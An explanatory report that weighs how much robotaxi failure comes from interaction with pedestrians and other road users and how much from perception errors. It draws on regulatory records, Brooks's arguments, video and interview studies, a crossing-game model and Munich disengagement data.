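# How much of autonomous vehicle failure comes from interaction with people, and how much from perception

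## How driverless cars work and how their failures are recorded

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while a computer does all of the driving. The computer has two jobs. It must identify what is on the road, such as lanes, signals, parked vans and people. It must also interact with the people, which means estimating what a cyclist will do next, showing her what the car will do next, and obeying a police officer who waves traffic the wrong way around a crash. Robotaxis now fail in public often enough to have produced many records. How much of the trouble comes from interacting with people, and how much from failing to perceive what is on the road?

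Whether failures come from perception or interaction affects how they can be fixed and tested for. A company whose cars fail to detect people needs better sensors and more training images, and a regulator can test for the fault with a dummy on a closed track. Neither helps much if the car detects a person but misjudges her intentions, since a dummy can't reproduce a person's hesitation, gestures or changes of mind. Federal officials have already described one problem as a failure of interaction. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes its warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Some of these failures may still be due to perception, since a car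 that drives into a fire scene may have failed to detect a hose rather than misunderstood a firefighter.

### What counts as driverless

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and regulators use its scale. At Level 0 the human does everything. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, defines the other five. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.

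The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, gives examples of the levels of automation in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2. The robotaxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5.

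A Level 4 car can drive itself only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions its makers designed it for. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, also covers cases where the car cannot continue. The system should then reach a "minimal risk condition", in practice a stable stop. A person elsewhere, called a remote assistant, may give the car information, advice or a new goal. The rules treat remote drivers, who brake and steer from a distance, as having a separate job.

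### One pedestrian, four stages

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph down a city street when a woman steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the four stages in which the traditional design responds to her.

The first stage is perception, in which software uses sensor data to detect and classify objects, estimate their positions and velocities, and work out where the car could drive. A Waymo's sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software might identify a pedestrian, for example, and estimate where she is and that she is moving left at walking pace. Prediction then forecasts where she and everyone else nearby will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses those forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path and speed, and control turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, throttle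 and brakes. Many systems also carry a detailed map, which reduces how much they have to work out from sensor data.

Errors at different stages look different to a bystander, though there is some overlap. If perception misses a pedestrian, the car carries on as if the road were empty. If perception mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a person, the car brakes hard for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it. If the car detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that she will wait at the kerb, it also carries on, and brakes only once she is clearly in the road. A prediction error can also make the car too cautious, as when it waits for two people who are only chatting beside a crossing. A planning error might make the car swerve into the cycle lane when a gentle stop would have been enough. In a control error, the plan is sound but the car doesn't follow it accurately, for example stopping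 a metre too late.

A witness often cannot tell these apart. At 25 mph the car covers about 11 metres a second. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 12.5 metres to stop. If it begins braking half a second late, it travels about 18 metres and stops just short of the woman. If it begins a full second late, it needs nearly 24 metres and hits her. The witness sees the car brake late, but not whether it was slow to detect her or wrongly predicted what she would do.

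California's definition of the driving task includes sounding the horn, signalling and gesturing, as well as steering, braking and watching the road. The four stages do not obviously cover this communication. A human driver settles many encounters with a nod, but a car with nobody in it has to convey the same message with its lights and horn, or by slowing early enough for the pedestrian to notice. The planning stage handles most of this.

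### Why the stages are harder to separate now

Few recent systems keep the four stages fully apart. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how a separate module can do well by its own measure and still serve the next one badly. A detector may score highly on tests that have little to do with planning, and a predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Engineers have responded by training several stages together, using mistakes in the final driving to adjust all the earlier stages. They call such systems end-to-end. In the purest version, one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach.

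Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its design as one large model with two parts. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data and still outputs recognisable objects, along with numerical summaries for later stages. A slower part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail, so the slow part only supplies hints. Waymo's approach may differ less from Tesla's than this suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to planned paths as well as to lists of objects.

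The list of objects matters most for assigning blame. After a crash involving a modular system, an engineer can check the log to see whether the pedestrian was on the list and where the system predicted she would go. A pure end-to-end network may have no such list. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for the approach. The problem varies in degree, because many systems called "end-to-end" keep a good deal of internal structure. The log belongs to the company, whichever type of system the car uses.

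### Three kinds of failure

Because the stages overlap, it makes more sense to sort failures by what would have prevented them than by which piece of software was running at the time.

- A **perception failure** is one that a correct account of the objects and signals around the car would have prevented. The car does not pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes, and so does not slow.
- An **interaction failure** is a failure to read, signal to or negotiate with people whom the car had correctly detected. A pedestrian waves the car through, and it stays where it is until the traffic behind starts hooting.
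- A **judgement failure** is a wrong action in a scene that the car had correctly perceived, where misreading people was not the cause. The car detects deep water across the road and drives into it.

Real cases can be hard to place.

### The records

No public record uses these three categories. Regulators and cities built their records for other purposes, and each has its own blind spots.

**California's disengagement reports** are the oldest of them. From 2014 the state required every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles to report its disengagements once a year. A disengagement is an event in which a vehicle left autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required a human to take over. The companies wrote the reports and gave the causes themselves. The last set covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California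 DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports exclude simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit. A company needs that permit before it can charge passengers, so companies that succeeded moved their main business out of the record. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

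In April 2026 it abolished them. Disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, because it swept in precautionary and routine interventions along with real malfunctions. What replaces it is a set of narrower reports, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes:

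- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company must give the length of the stop and say whether the car blocked emergency vehicles. A stop that ends when a remote assistant offers advice does not count.
- **Hard braking.** The company must name the type of object that set off the braking, which is as close as any of these reports comes to asking what the car perceived. But the duty covers only test permits, and only roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The woman on the 25 mph street would never appear.
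- **System failures.** In testing, these are malfunctions that led a test driver to take over.
- **Miles driven.** Companies now report these for commercial service as well as testing.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports, for commercial services, were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Since July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have also been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, but the rules specify no penalty.

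Federal crash reports come from the manufacturers and operators named in NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit, if an air bag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage also go into that report if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. A crash counts even if the automated car touched nothing, provided its braking or steering allegedly contributed to a collision between others.

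NHTSA calls these reports "a primary source of information" on possible defects, and they are the only national collection of driverless crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that first reports may be incomplete and unverified, that one crash may appear more than once, and that companies do not have to give their mileage or fleet size. Readers depend heavily on the narrative to learn the cause of a crash, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025. Before then, a car scraping its underside on a car park ramp counted as a reportable crash, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable. The reports also leave out failures that involve no crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine for twenty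 minutes without touching it.

**Recall filings** are also written by the companies. A manufacturer that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describe the defect and say how it will fix it. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. Recall filings often describe a fault more fully than crash reports do, but they cover only what the company has accepted, sometimes under pressure, as a safety defect. Faults that engineers correct in routine updates don't appear in them.

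**NHTSA's investigations** often put pressure on companies to issue recalls. The agency can open one because of crash reports, complaints or incidents without a crash, and it begins with a preliminary evaluation. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* traces one from its opening to a recall. In May 2026 the agency opened an evaluation of Avride, whose cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without yielding. NHTSA had written of possible "inappropriate assertiveness", which describes the cars' behavior but doesn't identify which part of the software was at fault. An investigation has to establish whether a defect exists, but it can close without much explanation of why the car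 behaved as it did.

**The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)** is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, states a probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot enforce. Its reports are more thorough than anything else in the public record, but the board chooses which accidents to investigate, takes on few of them, and often needs more than a year for each.

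**City complaints** depend on people reporting a car. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, opposing a Waymo expansion, sent state regulators a series of 911 calls about erratic driving and about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls probably covered only a fraction of incidents, because most of the stops it heard of happened late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. According to the California State Assembly paper, the state's motor vehicle department had learned of such stops only from social media and the news. A complaint records where a car stopped and for how long, but not what the car had detected.

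### Who runs robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. It reached 14 cities in September with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it operated in 15 metropolitan areas with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It reportedly wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, a company record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

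Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, those driven with no human behind the wheel, through June 2026. About 242 million of them were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The total excludes Waymo's newer cities.

Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller American services, and in China the main operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Cruise, once Waymo's chief rival in San Francisco, no longer operates because General Motors stopped funding it in late 2024, but its cars still appear in the older crash data. IIHS points out that Waymo is the only American company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile. Most of the American data on driverless service therefore covers Waymo's cars, which carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla's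 cars rely on cameras, and their mix of failures could well be different.

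## The case that people are the main unsolved problem

A robotaxi could correctly detect every pedestrian, cyclist and van and still get stuck at a crossing, because who goes first often depends on small signals between people. Some researchers think this kind of negotiation is the main thing driverless cars still cannot do. Cars that never hit anyone could make the problem worse, because people who trust a car to stop have less reason to give way to it.

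### Brooks's argument

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, made the case in an August 2017 IEEE Spectrum article, *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*. He drew his examples from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he lived. On a dark country road, he wrote, pedestrians get out of the way of any car because they can't tell whether the driver has seen them. On the narrow residential streets near his home, pedestrians and drivers treat each other as equals. People walking along a main road expect a driver waiting in a side street to let them pass, but they want some acknowledgement before they step in front of the car. People crossing between junctions wait for a gap, step out cautiously and check that the next car is slowing before they go further. When snow blocks the pavements, people walk in the road and expect drivers to respect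 that.

Customs differ even within one city. In Central Square, a busier part of Cambridge, pedestrians mostly use the marked crossings and look into approaching cars to see what the driver is paying attention to. They sometimes wave through a driver who has waited a long time to join the main road. In parts of New York, people avoid eye contact to force the other party to yield. Brooks concluded that a car that can drive in one area might be poorly equipped for another, even though its sensors detect much the same lanes and bodies in both.

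Brooks imagined a driverless car at a stop sign with two people standing on the corner. They may be about to cross, or they may be chatting, or they may be a parent and child waiting for the school bus. Even if the car perceives them correctly, it still has to decide how long to wait. If it waits for everyone who might cross, it holds up the traffic behind. If it goes whenever people hesitate, everyone on foot must keep clear of it, as they would of a car on a dark country road. Brooks expected companies to choose waiting, and predicted "very wimpy drivers" that would slow everybody down and anger them.

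He expected people to take advantage of the cars. Bored bystanders would pretend to step off the kerb, which they don't do to human drivers because the drivers might retaliate. Pedestrians and motorists would come to hold the cars in contempt. At least one manufacturer had told him that it feared drivers would bully automated cars, and that it was making its test cars look like ordinary models.

Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, a blog post from the same year, considers what the car itself has to communicate. When a waiting Uber blocks a one-way street, a soft honk may persuade its driver to pull forward, while a loud one may make him stay put out of spite. Any honk is rude if the driver is helping a frail person out of the car. A self-driving car must also work out what a wave means and whether the person waving has authority, is being polite or is making mischief. Some of this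 is a perception problem, such as recognising a police officer wearing a raincoat over the uniform.

Brad Templeton, then involved with the delivery-robot company Starship, accepted that the problem was real but thought engineers would solve it. His *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* proposes starting on easier roads and having remote staff interpret the occasional gesture. It also suggests that a car could detect a pedestrian's gaze with infrared light, much as a camera flash produces red eyes in photographs, and flash a light back to show it had seen them. Templeton also recalled that an early Google car got stuck at a four-way stop because it yielded too readily, and Google had to program it to assert its turn.

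Another proposal was to change how people behave, even though the promise had been that driverless cars would fit into streets as they were. In 2018 The Verge quoted Andrew Ng, the founder of the driverless car company Drive.ai, as saying that government should ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around the cars. Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could immediately prevent many road deaths without driverless cars by asking people not to drive drunk.

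Brooks has since observed Waymo's cars in San Francisco, where he took about two dozen rides in 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* describes an encounter he had on foot that November. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside Brooks's house, on a steep and narrow hill, and the load stuck out past the edge of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and began to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off. It tried again within a minute, and then a third time, before it turned and drove back up the hill. He infers that a remote assistant had told it to turn around.

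The story supports Brooks's argument only in part. The car did not treat a man walking at its bonnet as an instruction to go away, which is an interaction failure. But Brooks also believes that it had not detected the delivery driver, which would be a perception failure. He says any human would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned around. The car's failure to predict the truck's route is closer to a judgement failure.

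Brooks's forecasts have also had mixed results. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he was acknowledging that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, though remote staff helped. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count such services as driverless when scoring a related forecast, but still objected that bystanders cannot communicate with the cars and so cannot cooperate with them. Robotaxis have reached a large scale without solving that problem. His remaining argument is that leaving it unsolved causes friction and requires human help. He now regards the rate of human intervention as the key measure because it will determine whether the business makes money.

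### What the video studies found

Brooks argued largely from what he saw on his own streets. Barry Brown of the universities of Copenhagen and Stockholm, Mathias Broth of Linköping University and Erik Vinkhuyzen of King's College London looked for the same problem in videos. Companies keep their cars' road performance secret, so the three collected 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, many of them shot from the back seat by enthusiasts. They examined individual sequences in depth and did not try to estimate how often problems occurred. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) reports that the cars had particular difficulty with yielding, or deciding when to give way and when to go.

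In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and waits for 11 seconds. The family start to walk across, but the car starts to move and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat rolls down the window to apologise and tells them the car is self-driving.

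Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) describes how road users combine small movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. On this account, the parents' wave offered the car the right of way. By stopping beside them, the car in effect declined and offered the right of way back. The family took 11 seconds to accept, and then the car withdrew its offer. They were nearly hit, even though each movement might have been defensible by itself.

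The clip is good evidence that this kind of failure happened, but it doesn't help much in estimating how common it was, because people upload videos when something interesting happens. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* notes that the footage mixed Waymo's cars with Tesla's. Tesla's customers were supervising a Level 2 system. The researchers also couldn't check the car's logs. The car slowed, so it had probably detected the family, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was still tracking them when it pulled away. The software is now more than three years old.

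Similar problems appear in newer fieldwork. In early 2026 Brown and Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping who studies how people interpret robots, discussed their observations in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*. Brown had filmed working systems in the United States, including at four-way stops, where drivers must work out between themselves who arrived first. The driverless cars stopped and took a very long time to go. Sometimes they then moved off at the same moment as another car and stopped again.

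Brown attributes this to timing. A human driver who sees another car creep forward, or slow slightly, treats that as a sign of what it will do and acts on it at once. A long pause is also a signal, because other drivers may take it as an invitation to go first and start moving before the driverless car does. Google's engineers had once made their car more assertive at this kind of junction, but assertiveness helps only if it comes at the right moment.

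Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period, filming from several angles. She and her colleagues then searched the recordings for encounters that went badly and annotated what each party did. A typical problem was a bus that stopped suddenly. Stopping may be the safest choice technically, but the people behind are in a hurry and cannot tell why the bus has stopped or when it will go. Pelikan argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A stopped vehicle is still in everyone's way, and they must work out what to do about it. If people are making room for the bus, it should accelerate promptly into the space.

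Neither researcher gives a count or says how often human drivers mishandle the same junctions. Waymo's cars may also have become less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) opens with two of them zigzagging between lanes in a San Francisco tunnel, astonishing the driver behind them. Before that, according to the article, they had been the politest cars on the road for years. But a car can be bold without being any better at reading people; Avride's recall, for example, was for merging without yielding.

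### The crossing game

Brooks's prediction that people would exploit timid cars has a mathematical counterpart. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled a crossing as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who would rather die than swerve has the best chance of winning. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) explains that pedestrians usually lose to human drivers, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. A driverless car is not drunk or distracted, and it follows the law.

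A simplified version needs only three quantities. Let p be the chance that the car yields, G the pedestrian's gain from crossing now, and H the harm if the car does not yield. Waiting is worth zero. She should cross if

p × G > (1 − p) × H

Suppose crossing now is worth 1, for the few seconds saved, and being hit is worth −1,000. Under the inequality, she should cross only if p is greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The table shows how quickly the answer changes around that point.

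| Chance that the car yields | Expected gain | Expected harm | Net value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 10 | −9.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 1 | −0.001 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.1 | +0.90 |
| 99.9999% | 0.999999 | 0.001 | +0.999 |

At a harm of 1,000, stepping out is a very bad bet when drivers fail to yield one time in a hundred, but it becomes a good one when cars fail only one time in ten thousand. That harm is surely too low for a death, but a higher figure only moves the threshold, so if H is a million, the pedestrian needs a car that fails less than about once in a million encounters. As p approaches 1, the expected harm approaches zero and the net value approaches the full gain of 1, for any finite H.

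So better perception can create the problem, because making a car more certain to detect a pedestrian and brake also makes it safer to step in front of. Millard-Ball's argument applies only where the car has room to stop, which it would not if someone stepped out 5 metres ahead of it at 25 mph.

Millard-Ball therefore expected that driverless cars would be slow in dense city centres and that some people would switch to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by removing crossings, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers. They could also accept the change and give more of the street to pedestrians, which he presented as an opportunity.

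Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, filmed himself stepping into a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco to see whether Waymos would stop. He tried more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) adds that he recorded over a dozen failures within a week. If the probability p that a car stops is 0.3, the expected harm of crossing is 700, so a pedestrian would do better to wait.

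Fowler measured how often a car gives way to someone who has paused at the edge of the road, but p in the game is how often it brakes for someone who keeps walking. A car could give way 30% of the time in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. Such a car would still reward pushy pedestrians and usually leave polite ones waiting. Fowler objected that Waymo was relying on its predictions of what he would do instead of following a law meant to protect him. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a marked crossing, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

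### Bluffing, blocking and climbing on the roof

*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 residents of American cities with driverless cars, chosen because they regularly met the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Ten described people taking advantage of the cars. One said it was easy to merge in front of a "robot car" because it would always stop. Another stepped off the kerb at the last second to make the cars react, and said it had become "really fun to play with them". A cyclist had slowed down in front of a Cruise car until it came to a complete stop.

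More interviewees described deferring to the cars than taking advantage of them. Nineteen said they were more cautious around the cars and 17 said they let them go first, though some people may have mentioned both. Twenty weren't sure whether the cars detected them. This may explain why so few took advantage, since pedestrians act on how likely they think a car is to stop, and many think the chance is low. If so, exploitation could grow as people gain experience with the cars. One frequent passenger said the cars stop even when nobody wants them to.

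Fourteen interviewees fell into a category that Nordhoff and colleagues call resisting. The category includes criticising the cars on social media and changing direction to avoid them, so 14 is not a count of attacks. The study cannot show how common any of this is on the street, because most participants came through a recruitment agency and a few came from a Reddit forum for self-driving enthusiasts. The researchers also submitted the paper in April 2024, before the more assertive driving that The Wall Street Journal described.

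Earlier research, which Nordhoff and colleagues summarise, is just as divided. In some experiments pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, and in others they waited for the car to stop completely. Some external displays made people trust the car and cross sooner, and others had no effect. Much of this research used simulators or asked people to imagine an encounter. Experiments with working robotaxis are small. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 participants met robotaxis at uncontrolled junctions in an area where they operate commercially.

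Local custom matters as well. *Stopping aside* (2023) analyses videos of a self-driving shuttle in Sion, Switzerland, where pedestrians stopped and stepped aside to let it pass, though they could have made it wait. The game doesn't account for courtesy, and people there may have felt they owed some to a bus with passengers.

People in San Francisco have been much less courteous. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, reports that a crowd in the Marina District cheered as a man jumped off a Waymo and others climbed on top of it. Three of the cars were stalled at one point, and police arrived shortly before 2 a.m. The caution that protects pedestrians can also trap passengers. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a rider stuck at a traffic light while a man outside tried the door handle, knocked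 on the window and waved a knife before walking away. The city has had a string of such incidents.

Better software is of limited help when people obstruct a car deliberately. The family at the kerb wanted to cooperate and the car misread them, so better gesture recognition would have helped. The men on the roof wanted the car to stay stuck, and even a perfect forecast of their movements would not have freed it. A human taxi driver in that crowd might have been stuck too, though he could have shouted or frightened people into moving.

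The alternatives are mostly political. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* lists four: acceptance, authority, separation and culture. Templeton had already sketched what authority might look like. The cars record everything, so annoyed passengers could send clips to the police, who would use face recognition to find someone who had jumped in front of cars 50 times and issue 50 tickets at once. He also saw a danger that if every inconvenienced passenger can file a complaint in seconds, cars may end up taking over the street.

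### Delay is not injury

One objection is that awkwardness and delay, such as hesitating at a four-way stop, annoy other drivers but do not hurt anyone. Waymo's *New Study* claims that the company's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers and protect pedestrians and cyclists better. Of Nordhoff's 52 interviewees, 32 named safety as a benefit of driverless cars, often because of the same caution that others found infuriating. Twenty-seven described cars getting stuck, but only eight described one that kept going and hit or nearly hit somebody. One of those eight was describing a Tesla whose human driver was asleep, not a driverless car.

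Brown and Pelikan would answer that stopping can be dangerous too. The family had to jump back from a car that had stopped for them. A vehicle stopped in a live lane makes others brake or steer around it, and it can hold up an ambulance. These situations can cause harm, but the videos and interviews do not show how often they have. So far, the people-first view has much stronger evidence of friction than of injuries.

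Companies face a trade-off between safety and delay. A car that is bad at predicting what people will do can still be safe if it waits long enough and keeps far enough away, but the waiting annoys people. To cut the delay, the company must let the car go sooner and accept smaller gaps, which leaves less margin for error when the car misjudges a pedestrian. Developers are working on planners that account for how people will react, which would ease the trade-off. Until those work well, the more assertively a robotaxi drives, the more its safety depends on predicting people's behavior as well as an experienced driver does.

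## The case that perception is still unsolved

To predict what a pedestrian will do, a car must first detect her and work out her past path and speed. Some researchers think cars still get this wrong so often that perception should be fixed first. On this view, some failures that look like poor judgement or social skill begin with an error in the car's list of detected objects.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, ran a couple of hundred tests in which her team drove cars at an inflatable dummy on a track at 40 mph, in automatic mode with hands off the wheel. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she reports that one system now on the market "cannot reliably detect a pedestrian". That system was driver assistance, so the result does not carry over directly to robotaxis. Her earlier IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*,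 argues that every company using computer vision is susceptible to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no reason. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about this problem.

Phil Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that good sensors and fast reactions make safety possible but do not guarantee it, because the car must also classify and track what it detects. However, he does not attribute every failure to perception. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, he suggested in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the software might struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign mounted on a bus.

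*EPSM* (2025) warns that a perception system can score well on the standard measures and still make errors that lead to severe accidents. Those measures record how accurately the system detects objects overall, so missing a child may lower the score no more than missing a parked car.

### How perception fails

Engineers can partly trade missed objects against false detections when they tune a detector. A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score, and the car reacts to those above some threshold. Suppose it gives a pedestrian in dark clothes 45% and a drifting plastic bag 40%. The car would ignore both with a threshold of 50% and brake for both with a threshold of 30%. Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by making the car wait until it detects an object in several camera frames, but then it reacts later.

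The two errors also do different kinds of harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose, and a missed object by how hard the car would eventually have to brake. At 25 mph, for example, a car that detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead must brake at about 3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it doesn't detect her until she is 10 metres away, it must brake twice as hard. At 6 metres, it must brake at more than 10 metres per second squared, which is beyond the grip of most tyres. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error, so most would have made little difference to the drive.

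*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds, in a mathematical model, that the same failure rate does more damage on open road than at junctions when the car is moving fast, but less when it is moving slowly.

Other errors develop over time. The software has to recognise a cyclist as the same person from frame to frame, and it keeps a track of her that records her identity, class and past positions. If her class switches back and forth between "cyclist" and "vehicle", the forecast of her path may change too. If the software loses the track, it drops her from its list of objects although she is still on the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises existing metrics for paying too little attention to consistency over time. The software can also keep a track but put the object in the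 wrong place. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats such measurement error and misdetection as the two fundamental classes of perception error.

Thin and hanging obstacles are hard to detect for physical reasons. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, the gap between them at 50 metres is about 9 centimetres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two beams while the road underneath it looks clear.

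Glare and sudden changes in light affect cameras more than other sensors. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes an early camera-only system, built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, that struggled when the light changed. It also needed several frames to judge the distance of a car that cut in front of it, which was dangerous at autobahn speeds. Modern camera systems have much better software, but they still have to infer distance, which lidar and radar measure directly.

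Occlusion, when one object hides another, is a different sort of problem because it calls for judgement about what the sensors can't detect. A car's sensors may have no view of a child behind an SUV, but the car can slow down in case one is there. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo struck the child, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

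### Thirty disengagements in Munich

Companies rarely let outsiders trace a failure through their software. Engineers at the Technical University of Munich could because their test vehicle, a Volkswagen van with cameras and lidar, ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 rides over four days in September 2025, on a 9.9 km route of suburban streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. The van drove itself for 236 km, and a human took over 30 times, or about once every 8 km. An expert then reviewed the recordings and assigned each takeover a root cause.

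| Root cause | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: lost an object it had been tracking | 8 | 26.7% |
| Perception: misread a traffic light | 4 | 13.3% |
| Planning: stuck behind stationary vehicles | 6 | 20% |
| Planning: no allowance for a hidden vehicle | 2 | 6.7% |
| Safety driver took over needlessly | 6 | 20% |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% |
| Localisation: van misjudged its own position | 1 | 3.3% |

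Perception therefore accounts for 40% of the disengagements and planning for 26.7%. Without the six needless takeovers, perception's share rises to half.

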